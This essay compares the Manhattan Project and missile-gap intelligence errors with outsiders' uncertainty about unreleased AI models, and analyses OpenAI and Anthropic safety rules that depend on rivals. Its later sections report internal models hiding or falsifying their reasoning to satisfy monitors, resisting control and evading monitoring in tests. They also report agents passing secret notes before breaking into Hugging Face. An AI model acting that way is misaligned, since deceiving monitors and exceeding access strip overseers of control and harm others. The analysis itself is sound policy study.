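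Uncertainty about Germany may also have affected how much risk the scientists accepted. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the physicist Edward Teller's worry that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and suggest that this uncertainty helps explain why speed took priority over caution. Teller's colleagues calculated that such an ignition was improbable, but some worry persisted until the first test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered two months earlier, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain the decision to go ahead with the test.

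### Forecasting Soviet missiles

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. The launch of the Sputnik satellite in October made the claim more convincing. That December, American intelligence agencies forecast that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs between mid-1960 and mid-1961. Howard Stoertz, a CIA official who reviewed the episode in 1968, called this forecast the period's greatest overestimate in a paper released with the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970).

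Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959, Premier Nikita Khrushchev announced that his country had organised mass production of ICBMs. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), reports that the agency's analysts had accepted his claim as fact by June.

Evidence against a crash programme was already accumulating. An expert panel that advised the CIA had expected the Soviet Union to carry out 30 to 40 test flights by July 1959. When it met in August, it found only 25 and concluded that the Soviet pace was "deliberate". The agencies adopted this view and lowered their forecasts, though not by nearly enough. The table compares their forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers with the numbers that analysts later established.

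| Operational launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint forecast, February 1960 | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force forecast, February 1960 | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |
| Joint estimate, September 1961 | – | 10–25 (September) | – | 75–125 |
| Air Force estimate, September 1961 | – | 50 | 100 | 250 |
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |

The joint forecast of February 1960 was 35 to 50 times too high for mid-1961. The September 1961 estimate was still somewhat high for that year, but its range for mid-1963 included the true figure.

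### Interests and missing evidence

Bird and Bird write in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA overview, that the armed services expected estimates of Soviet weapons to affect their shares of the defence budget. The Air Force, which operated America's bombers and long-range missiles, gave the highest estimates. In August 1960 it forecast 700 Soviet launchers by mid-1963, while the CIA's director favoured 400 and the Army and Navy 200, according to the text of *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965* published by the US State Department. Senators opposed to President Eisenhower, including John F. Kennedy, supported Air Force generals who said the country was in danger.

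Budget interests explain only part of the overestimate. The State Department had no missiles to buy, yet its intelligence chief's estimate of the Soviet programme fell between those of the CIA and the Air Force. Even the Army and Navy forecast was more than twice the actual number.

The Air Force also kept some of its evidence to itself. It had a long list of suspected launch sites, and a joint committee had to request the material in writing before other analysts could check it. The committee's working group then assessed about 95 possible locations and could confirm only the known test range at Tyuratam.

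Analysts disagreed about what this absence meant. The Air Force argued that the agencies were missing the sites. Army intelligence replied in a dissent to the August 1960 estimate that much of the direct evidence was negative and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Roland Inlow, a CIA missile analyst, had calculated that a force of the forecast size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and such a workforce should have left many traces. But the CIA could not search enough Soviet territory to be sure.

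The size of the search mattered. Sites discovered in 1961 typically had eight launchers, so 160 launchers would have meant about 20 sites. If the sites were scattered at random and analysts had searched a tenth of the likely territory, they would have had a 12% chance of missing all 20. If they had searched half, the chance would have been about one in a million. With only two sites, the chance of missing both after searching half the territory would have been 25%. Searching half the territory could therefore rule out a large force but not a small one, provided that analysts could recognise a site when they saw it.

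The agencies gave numbers anyway. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote in a draft briefing in February 1961 that he would have preferred to give none, because the evidence on deployment was so fragmentary. But he thought the possible threat was too serious for the agencies to leave them out.

### What the satellites changed

The CIA's U-2 spy planes might have settled the matter earlier. On 1 May 1960, Soviet forces shot one down on its way to photograph several suspected missile sites, and its loss ended the flights over the Soviet Union. In August, the first successful Corona satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the following year, improved images showed launch sites still under construction and ruled out many suspected ones.

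Similar evidence came from a human source, Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer working secretly for the CIA and the British. In spring 1961 he said that the missile gap was a hoax and that Khrushchev's ICBM force barely existed. His word alone did not settle the dispute, and in June the joint estimate was still 50 to 100 launchers. On 6 September the CIA's acting director told the White House that that figure was "probably too high" (Cabell, 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*).

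The agencies cut the figure to 10–25 two weeks later. In the US State Department's text of *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), they explained that Soviet leaders had probably chosen to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing a smaller replacement. The agencies had good coverage of just over half of the likely deployment areas, so the new figure still involved judgement. Air Force intelligence dissented, but it too had cut its estimate for mid-1961, from at least 120 launchers in June to about 50.

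The corrected estimate still credited the Soviet Union with 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, a number that had barely changed since June, and most of them were within reach of Europe. In intercontinental missiles, however, the United States had been ahead all along.

By then the alarm had shaped American policy for four years. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted to match the size of the new Minuteman missile force to that of the Soviet force. The military writer John D. Gresham reports that the head of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear arm, pressed for 10,000 missiles, about ten times as many as the country eventually built.

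Bird and Bird say the new estimate gave defence purchases in 1962 and 1963 a better basis. But the United States built about 1,000 Minuteman missiles, the first of which entered service in late 1962, a year after the correction. The false forecast helped create political support for a build-up, but it cannot by itself explain the build-up's size.

American analysts later made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, analysts in the 1960s underestimated Soviet ICBM deployments by about as many launchers as earlier estimates had overestimated them. They had not foreseen how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or overtake the American force. The American build-up that followed the supposed missile gap may therefore have helped to provoke the Soviet build-up.

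### Where the comparison with AI holds

In both cases, American analysts judged their rival's technical ability fairly well but misjudged its decisions. Germany had capable physicists but chose not to try to build a bomb during the war, and the Soviet Union had a working missile but chose to deploy only a few. Analysts could make a similar mistake with AI if they assume that a country with talented researchers and powerful chips has decided to race.

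Politicians and researchers already use these precedents. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that a US congressional commission called in 2024 for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches experts at most mental work. The paper argues that China does not yet seem set on a race to superintelligence and that the United States should avoid provoking one. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on the two historical cases, treats both as mistaken sprints and warns against assuming that AI is a race. The cases are a good reason to check whether a rival is racing, but they cannot show how often such fears are wrong, because they were chosen as examples of mistaken fear.

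### Where it fails

Missiles were unusually easy to verify once satellites could search for them. An ICBM needed a fixed launcher, rail links and housing for its crews, and the early sites took about two years to build. Rendall and colleagues write that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Analysts can count data centres from above, but a photograph does not show which model is running inside or how capable it is. Finding no sign of an advanced model in such images is therefore almost no evidence that none exists.

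A count would also be less informative for AI than it was for missiles. Analysts knew roughly how far a Soviet missile could fly and how large a warhead it could carry, so they could learn most of what they needed by counting launchers. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that new capabilities can surprise even a model's developers. A government could steal a complete copy of a rival's model and still need months of testing to learn what it can do.

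AI is easier to judge in one respect, because anyone can test a model that a rival lab has released, whereas nobody outside Germany could test a German reactor in 1943. For unreleased models, the closest precedents are the papers at Strasbourg and Penkovsky's reports, which came from inside the rival's programme. The Allies obtained the papers by invading, and the CIA could check Penkovsky's claims against satellite photographs. An insider's account of an unreleased model is much harder to confirm without access to the model.

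## Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 19 July 2025, the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, a standard that fewer than 9% of human contestants meet each year. The organisers had asked AI companies not to share results until 28 July, as Edwards (2025) reported in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement*. In early August OpenAI launched a different model, GPT-5, while the olympiad model was to remain unreleased for months. Anyone who judged OpenAI by GPT-5 would therefore have underestimated its best work in mathematics.

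### The "hidden frontier"

That example opens *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary by Delaney and Acharya in the online publication AI Frontiers. They described the models that exist only inside labs as a hidden frontier that is both America's greatest technological advantage and a serious vulnerability.

A model that can do the work of software engineers and researchers helps its owner build the next model. Selling access gives competitors the same help, so the advantage comes from using the model without selling it. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI, and its engineers had a coding assistant that outsiders could not buy. Delaney and Acharya expected labs to keep more to themselves as models got better at AI research.

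Internal models are mainly vulnerable to theft. Training a frontier model cost close to $1 billion and required chips that US export controls aim to keep from rivals such as China, so stealing one could be far more attractive than building one. Internal models are the better target because a thief who waited for the release would be months behind. Google described its security for Gemini 2.5 as in line with level 2 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, where level 5 means protection against the world's most capable attackers. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned how its researchers designed models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 internal models at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Delaney and Acharya also feared sabotage, because an attacker who corrupted a model that helps to train its successors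 could damage those successors too.

If such a theft succeeded, a foreign government could know more about an American lab's best model than the American government did. Delaney and Acharya wrote that policymakers were "flying blind" and wanted officials to test models earlier in development. But their evidence for the size of the gap was weak, because it came mostly from one model that excelled at competition mathematics, and GPT-5 may have been better at other work.

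### Evidence from mathematics

Stronger evidence came a year later, on 10 August 2026, when Anthropic reported that an unreleased research version of its model Claude had attempted the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs the distribution of prime numbers. The attempt failed, but Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis places them, up from the previous proven minimum of 41.6%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the hypothesis as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

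On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an unreleased Claude model. Scientific American's assessment in August may have been fair to the published paper, but it was a poor guide to what Anthropic's models would do within three and a half months. Readers outside the company had little other information.

OpenAI had its own breakthrough between those two dates. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September it heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. It set out to test the new model on all the problems that were still open. Many copies of the model worked together as agents, which can use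 tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". On 5 September, the internal model settled the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can break down. OpenAI called this model "significantly more capable" than Astra. When OpenAI published the proof on 8 September, its customers learned that the company already had a stronger internal model when it released Astra.

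The rumour that helped to start the effort was wrong. It came from work by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, who had solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI spent most of a week trying to match a result that they did not have, and discovered the mistake only after finishing its own proof, when it contacted them to offer a joint announcement. The mistake resembles the American belief in a German atomic bomb, though it was much smaller in scale and had a useful outcome. OpenAI said it also started the effort because its internal model had suddenly improved, so the rumour may have affected little more than the timing. The company said that it kept its usual safeguards throughout.

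On 6 October OpenAI published hundreds more results from the same internal model. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counted 722 papers, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reported that 372 results solved or substantially advanced open problems. Almost all of these came from a single agent working from a single prompt. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 10,000 agents working at once solved Navier–Stokes, so the October results are better evidence of what the model could do routinely.

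### How long models stay inside

The table gives the dates for six models. Where a model was still unreleased at the last known date, the lag is a minimum.

| Model | Internal existence | First outside sign | Release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's olympiad model | By 19 July 2025 | 19 July 2025 | Unreleased on 28 August 2025 | At least 40 days |
| Claude, zeta-function result | By 10 August 2026 | 10 August 2026 | No known date | Unknown |
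| GPT-6 Astra | Weeks before launch | By 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Weeks |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | In training from 28 August 2026 | 8 September 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 88 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Before launch, date unknown | By 17 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Unknown |
| Claude, Riemann proof | By 20 November 2026 | 20 November 2026 | Unreleased on 24 November 2026 | At least 4 days |

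Anthropic described both the August Claude and the November Claude as unreleased research versions. If they were the same model, the minimum lag in the last row rises to 106 days.

The Astra entry relies on OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, a page for business customers, which mentions that staff had the model "weeks before launch". Altman previewed it in public on 1 September, which gave outsiders about two days' notice.

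These lags are not strictly comparable, because the Navier–Stokes entry starts during training and the Astra entry starts when staff received the finished model. They also measure time rather than capability. Even if a lab always released its models after two months, its unreleased models could get further ahead of its public ones if progress sped up. The table can include only models that a company has chosen to mention or release.

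Outsiders sometimes have to look for clues about unreleased models in a company's wording. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is "the first model we are deploying externally" to reach the High level for AI self-improvement in the company's safety framework. The word "externally" leaves open whether an internal model had reached that level earlier.

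### What outsiders can infer from a result

A correct proof shows that, by the date of publication, the lab had a system that could at least solve that problem, given enough computation and help. Outsiders can check these results without relying on the lab's word, because OpenAI and Alpöge published proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

The cost is harder to establish. OpenAI said its agents produced about 300 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, across all the problems in the September effort. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calculated that this output would cost $15 million at Astra's public price, but added that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run. A lab could use the same ability much more widely if a result cost a few hundred dollars than if it cost millions.

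A reader of the finished proof also cannot tell how much people helped. OpenAI's account shows that staff steered the agents a good deal. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the Navier–Stokes problem. After the agents solved a version of the Euler problem, staff moved more of them to Navier–Stokes and supplied the Euler solution. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

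A dispute over credit showed how little outsiders could check. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of his progress with Alpöge and adopted their method. The OpenAI mathematician Sébastien Bubeck denied this and said that the internal model had solved the Euler problem by quite different means, Scientific American reported. OpenAI stated that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before it was public. But it conceded that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products had helped improve its models. OpenAI holds the relevant training data and logs, although it offered to show the pair its prompts.

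This concession also suggests that an employee of one lab who uses a rival lab's product may give the rival information about unpublished work, even if nobody at the rival lab reads it.

Published successes are a selected sample. In September OpenAI tried all the open Millennium problems and a few others, but announced solutions only to Navier–Stokes and Euler. The October release was more informative because it included statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. Outsiders can use these figures to estimate a success rate, at least for the kinds of problem the company chose.

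Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, so a model that proves theorems may be much less impressive at tasks without clear answers. The proof provides almost no evidence about how the model behaves with access to a company's systems.

Publication dates can also mislead. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), Alpöge thought he had picked a "horrible" moment to go public but could not bear to wait any longer, so he had evidently held the proof for some time. His announcement gives only the latest date by which Anthropic's model could do such work.

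### What employees told Axios

According to the Axios report of 24 November, the gap extended well beyond mathematics. Mills wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, with rapid progress in science, cybersecurity and AI research. Her sources said that these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy human monitors. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release the models safely. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

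The sources were anonymous, and because the article gave no test scores, readers cannot tell how much "far more powerful" means. Alarmed people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than their calmer colleagues. But more than two dozen sources are hard to dismiss, and public documents support part of their account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model already on sale, reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was concealing messages in ordinary text, and judged it better behaved overall. If a released model has a mild form of the problem, stronger internal models could plausibly have a worse one.

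Several employees told Mills that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff feared that their leaders would put profit ahead of safety. At least some executives have heard the warnings. On 1 September Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences of this" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI creators race to understand their creations*). He later endorsed a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist for industry-wide limits on AI development.

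Staff who run tests probably have more detailed knowledge than their leaders. They see individual failures and know which checks a team shortened to meet a deadline, while an executive may see a summary that several managers have edited. Alternatively, both groups may know the same facts but disagree about how much risk to accept. Mills's article does not show which explanation is right, and better internal reporting would help only in the first case.

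A lab's own staff can also be unaware of what its models are doing. OpenAI's agents passed secret notes to one another for months before they broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

Both companies replied to Mills. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that its responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". It added that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Neither company disputed in its reply that the internal models are much stronger.

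### What OpenAI's board did not know

In November 2023 OpenAI's directors removed Altman for not being "consistently candid", but gave few details. Helen Toner, one of those directors, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had withheld information for years and had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, so that they could not judge how well those processes worked.

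OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts are partly compatible, since directors may lose trust in an executive because they cannot check what he tells them. When Altman was dismissed, most of OpenAI's employees sided with him and threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

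If Toner's account is right, OpenAI's directors found out about ChatGPT only because it was public. If a model stays inside the company, directors who depend on the chief executive for information can't learn about it from a public release.

### The case for holding a model back

Labs have good reasons to keep a model in-house for a time. They need to test it, and a model that can find unknown security flaws would be dangerous if attackers had it. Delaney and Acharya proposed using the months before release as an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms could use the new model to repair software before attackers had anything similar. The labs already do some of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each reserve their most capable cybersecurity configurations for vetted users, according to analyst firm Futurum Group's commentary *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

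Some people want to extend the delay indefinitely. Mills describes one option in which the companies would keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. This would limit misuse by outsiders, but Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the option would do nothing about a model that misbehaves inside the lab.

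Models may even have weaker safeguards when used internally. In September, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs had not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that labs had not always switched on their safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged running models without some safeguards during tests that led to break-ins. OpenAI has since tightened its rules. Its system card for Astra describes encrypting copies of the model, monitoring all internal work in which the model uses tools, and requiring it to pass an alignment test before staff can use it. Outsiders know of these measures mainly from OpenAI's own description.

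Holding a model back would also strengthen the incentive that Delaney and Acharya identified. If only one lab can use the best model for AI research, it may pull further ahead, and its rivals would have to guess by how much. OpenAI said it published its Navier–Stokes proof while the model was still in training because it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress. In October it said it was working to release the model responsibly. Publishing results early gives others some warning without giving them the model, though OpenAI still decides which results they see. An adaptation buffer requires at least this warning, because defenders cannot prepare for a model they do not know exists.

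## Lab safety rules that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish safety policies in which some precautions depend on a competitor's progress or conduct. A guess about a rival's unreleased model can therefore affect how carefully a lab has to treat its own. The policies are largely voluntary, and both companies have rewritten them.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

The oldest of these rules is in OpenAI's Charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with the project and start assisting it. The company defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case, but suggests that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two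 years".

To apply the rule, OpenAI would have to forecast a rival's progress two years ahead and decide whether the rival shared its values. The Charter names nobody to make these judgements and does not require OpenAI to announce them. It also has no test for "value-aligned", so an executive who did not want to stop competing could always decide that the rival did not qualify. Even so, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* cites the clause and a cap on shareholders' returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome.

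Under this clause, believing that a rival is ahead leads to restraint, because a lab that expects to join the winner has less reason to cut corners. Lower enmity has a similar effect in the race models. But this works only if people expect OpenAI to keep the promise, and the promise's status is now unclear. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) sets out five principles for the company without repeating the promise or mentioning the Charter, which was still on OpenAI's website two months later. Altman does expect periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

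### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could contribute to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. It tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

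A section on "marginal risk" lets OpenAI lower its requirements in an area if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that its own precautions would then do less to reduce the total risk. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

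OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, assesses safeguards and makes recommendations. The company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Nobody outside OpenAI has to agree that a rival's conduct justifies the change.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the policy, mentions only a rival that "releases" a dangerous system, but the policy also covers a rival that develops one. This matters because OpenAI can test a released model but would need inside information to confirm anything about an unreleased one. OpenAI's advisory group is instructed to review other companies' deployments and any public evidence of their safeguards. That evidence can be limited even after a release, as it was for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

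Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared. OpenAI must still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, which limits how far it can relax them. If every lab adopted the same clause, none could use it to drop below the least careful developer, but all could move close to that developer's level.

In May 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August it promised a revision.

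### Anthropic's conditions for delay

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. But *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the policy's third version, points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. The current text, which took effect on 8 July 2026, includes three commitments that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models. Anthropic would consider its models highly capable if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research had dramatically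 accelerated AI progress.

The first commitment applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed until it can. This duty ends if Anthropic stops believing it has a significant lead.

Under the second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors at or near the same level can make strong safety arguments, it must match or exceed their precautions, and again must delay until it has done so. Under the third, if a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

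None of these commitments requires a delay when a rival is close and careless, or when the rival's safeguards are unknown. Anthropic could then argue that its model adds little to the risk that other developers already impose. If that argument plays a major role in a risk report, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision. If the industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare Anthropic's capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals. Anthropic publishes these reports but may remove trade secrets and other sensitive details.

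Google DeepMind set a looser condition in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry, and wrote that its own adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

The table compares the two OpenAI clauses with Anthropic's two commitments to delay.

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Who judges | Announcement |
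|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter: stop and assist | A safety-conscious rival is close to AGI | A forecast, typically of success within two years | Not specified | Not required |
| OpenAI's framework: may lower safeguards | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Required |
| Anthropic's policy: delay when in the lead | Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and no rival soon will | Clear evidence | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No separate notice; regular risk reports |
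| Anthropic's policy: match careful rivals | All rivals at or near that level can show that risk is contained | Strong evidence | The same | The same |

Under the two companies' safety policies, knowing nothing about rivals keeps OpenAI's safeguards in place but leaves Anthropic with no duty to delay. OpenAI must confirm what a rival has done before it relaxes any safeguard, whereas Anthropic's two duties to delay apply only if it has evidence about its rivals. The first of these duties takes clear evidence to start, but losing confidence in its lead is enough to end it.

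Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. In April 2026, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

### How labs learn about each other

A lab can test a rival's product on the day it launches, but this reveals little about models the rival hasn't released, such as the internal model OpenAI used to settle the Navier–Stokes problem. Benchmark scores have the same limitation, and a company can choose which of its own results to publish.

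New employees may know about unreleased work at their old lab, but that knowledge goes out of date once they leave. Job candidates also have reasons to tailor what they tell each company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Amodei finds that other companies become much more interested in a practice after hearing this from a few candidates. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would give its rivals a false idea of how much the practice matters in recruiting. That mistake could improve safety, but a candidate who exaggerated how soon a model would launch might reduce it.

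Leaks and rumours can provide more current information about rivals than released products do, but they can also be less accurate. OpenAI could clear up the false rumour behind its Navier–Stokes effort by contacting the mathematicians involved, but a lab is much less likely to tell a competitor when it will release a model.

Investors hear forecasts from companies that want their money, so what they pass on may make a rival seem closer to a breakthrough than it is. Suppliers see orders for chips and data centres long before a product appears, but the same chips can train a new model or serve existing customers. Some companies play several of these roles. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic, invests in it and supplies it with computing power.

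Stock-market filings are a newer source. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that by late October 2026 Anthropic had filed its registration document with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies can face legal penalties for false statements in such documents, so their revenue and spending figures are more reliable than rumours. But the accounts cover past periods. The risk sections list many things that may never happen, so a warning that safety work could delay a product does not mean the company expects a delay.

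Even an accurate announcement that a lab has slowed training can mislead rivals about the timing of its next release. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, and said that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. A rival could reasonably have concluded that OpenAI's next release was some way off, but OpenAI launched Astra 16 days later.

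Executives' remarks about who is ahead can be just as hard to use. In the November 2026 essay that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But the lead that matters under Anthropic's policy depends on how soon a competitor could build a highly capable model. Sales may not show this, because a lab can have models it isn't selling, as OpenAI did with its internal mathematics model.

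### Two labs that each expect the other to launch

Suppose labs A and B each finish training a highly capable model on 1 March and plan 12 weeks of testing. Each then hears, wrongly, that the other will launch in four weeks, and cuts its testing to four weeks. Both release their models on 29 March, so neither gains a lead, and each model has had eight weeks less testing than planned.

Suppose two labs each have a model with a serious flaw, and each week of testing has a 10% chance of finding it. Twelve weeks of testing would miss a model's flaw 28% of the time, and four weeks would miss it 66% of the time. If both labs cut testing from twelve weeks to four, the chance that at least one releases a model with an undetected flaw would rise from 49% to 88%.

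In this example, each lab then sees its rival launch on the predicted date and concludes that the rumour was true. Because the labs' own reactions made the false rumour come true, they may never discover the mistake, unlike the American analysts who eventually learned that the Soviet missiles they had feared did not exist.

OpenAI's marginal-risk clause would not permit the shorter tests, because a rumour about a launch date does not confirm that a rival lacks safeguards. Using the clause would also require a public announcement, which might alert the other lab to the misunderstanding. But the framework sets no minimum testing period, so OpenAI could shorten its tests without the clause if the advisory group still found the safeguards sufficient and the leadership agreed. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the framework appeared shortly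 after reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

After the rushed launches, either lab might also be able to show that its rival really had released a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, and the original mistake would then have created the conditions for using OpenAI's clause.

Anthropic's policy leaves more room for the mistake. Both labs already have a highly capable model, so neither has the lead that would trigger the first commitment. The second applies only if there is strong evidence that the rival can show its risks are contained, and a rumour of an early launch suggests the opposite. The decision would then depend on judgement. If the argument about marginal risk played a major role, Anthropic's board and trust would have to approve the decision, but they might be relying on the same rumour.

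Knowing that the other lab planned 12 weeks of testing would have prevented the mistake. If both labs followed Anthropic's policy and could show each other their plans and safety arguments, the second commitment would require each to match the other's precautions. If one lab had really been far ahead, it would instead have needed to know how long its rival would take to build a comparable model, because a false belief that the rival was nearly finished would have ended the leader's duty to delay.

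Accurate information would not remove every temptation to shorten testing. A lab that learned its rival planned to test for 12 weeks might test for 11 to launch first, as could happen in a race where the winner gains far more than the loser. The example shows only how better information could prevent a cut that both labs would regret.

### The defence of conditional rules

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that catastrophic risk depends on every developer. If one lab paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The paused lab would also lose some of its ability to do safety research. An unconditional promise could therefore make the world less safe if only the most careful company kept it.

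The research organisation GovAI partly agrees. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it argues that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. But GovAI worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The defence of these rules is most convincing when a rival really is close and careless, but that is also when the rival has most reason to hide its position. A lab that wants to go ahead then has an incentive to assume that its rival is close and careless. OpenAI's requirement for rigorous confirmation guards against this better than Anthropic's first commitment does.

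The defence also assumes that a careful lab needs to stay near the front. Amodei wants Anthropic to lead a "race to the top", in which it shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Mowshowitz replies that a lab could do this from second place, or tied for first. If he is right, a careful lab could lose its lead and still influence the others, though probably not if it fell far behind.

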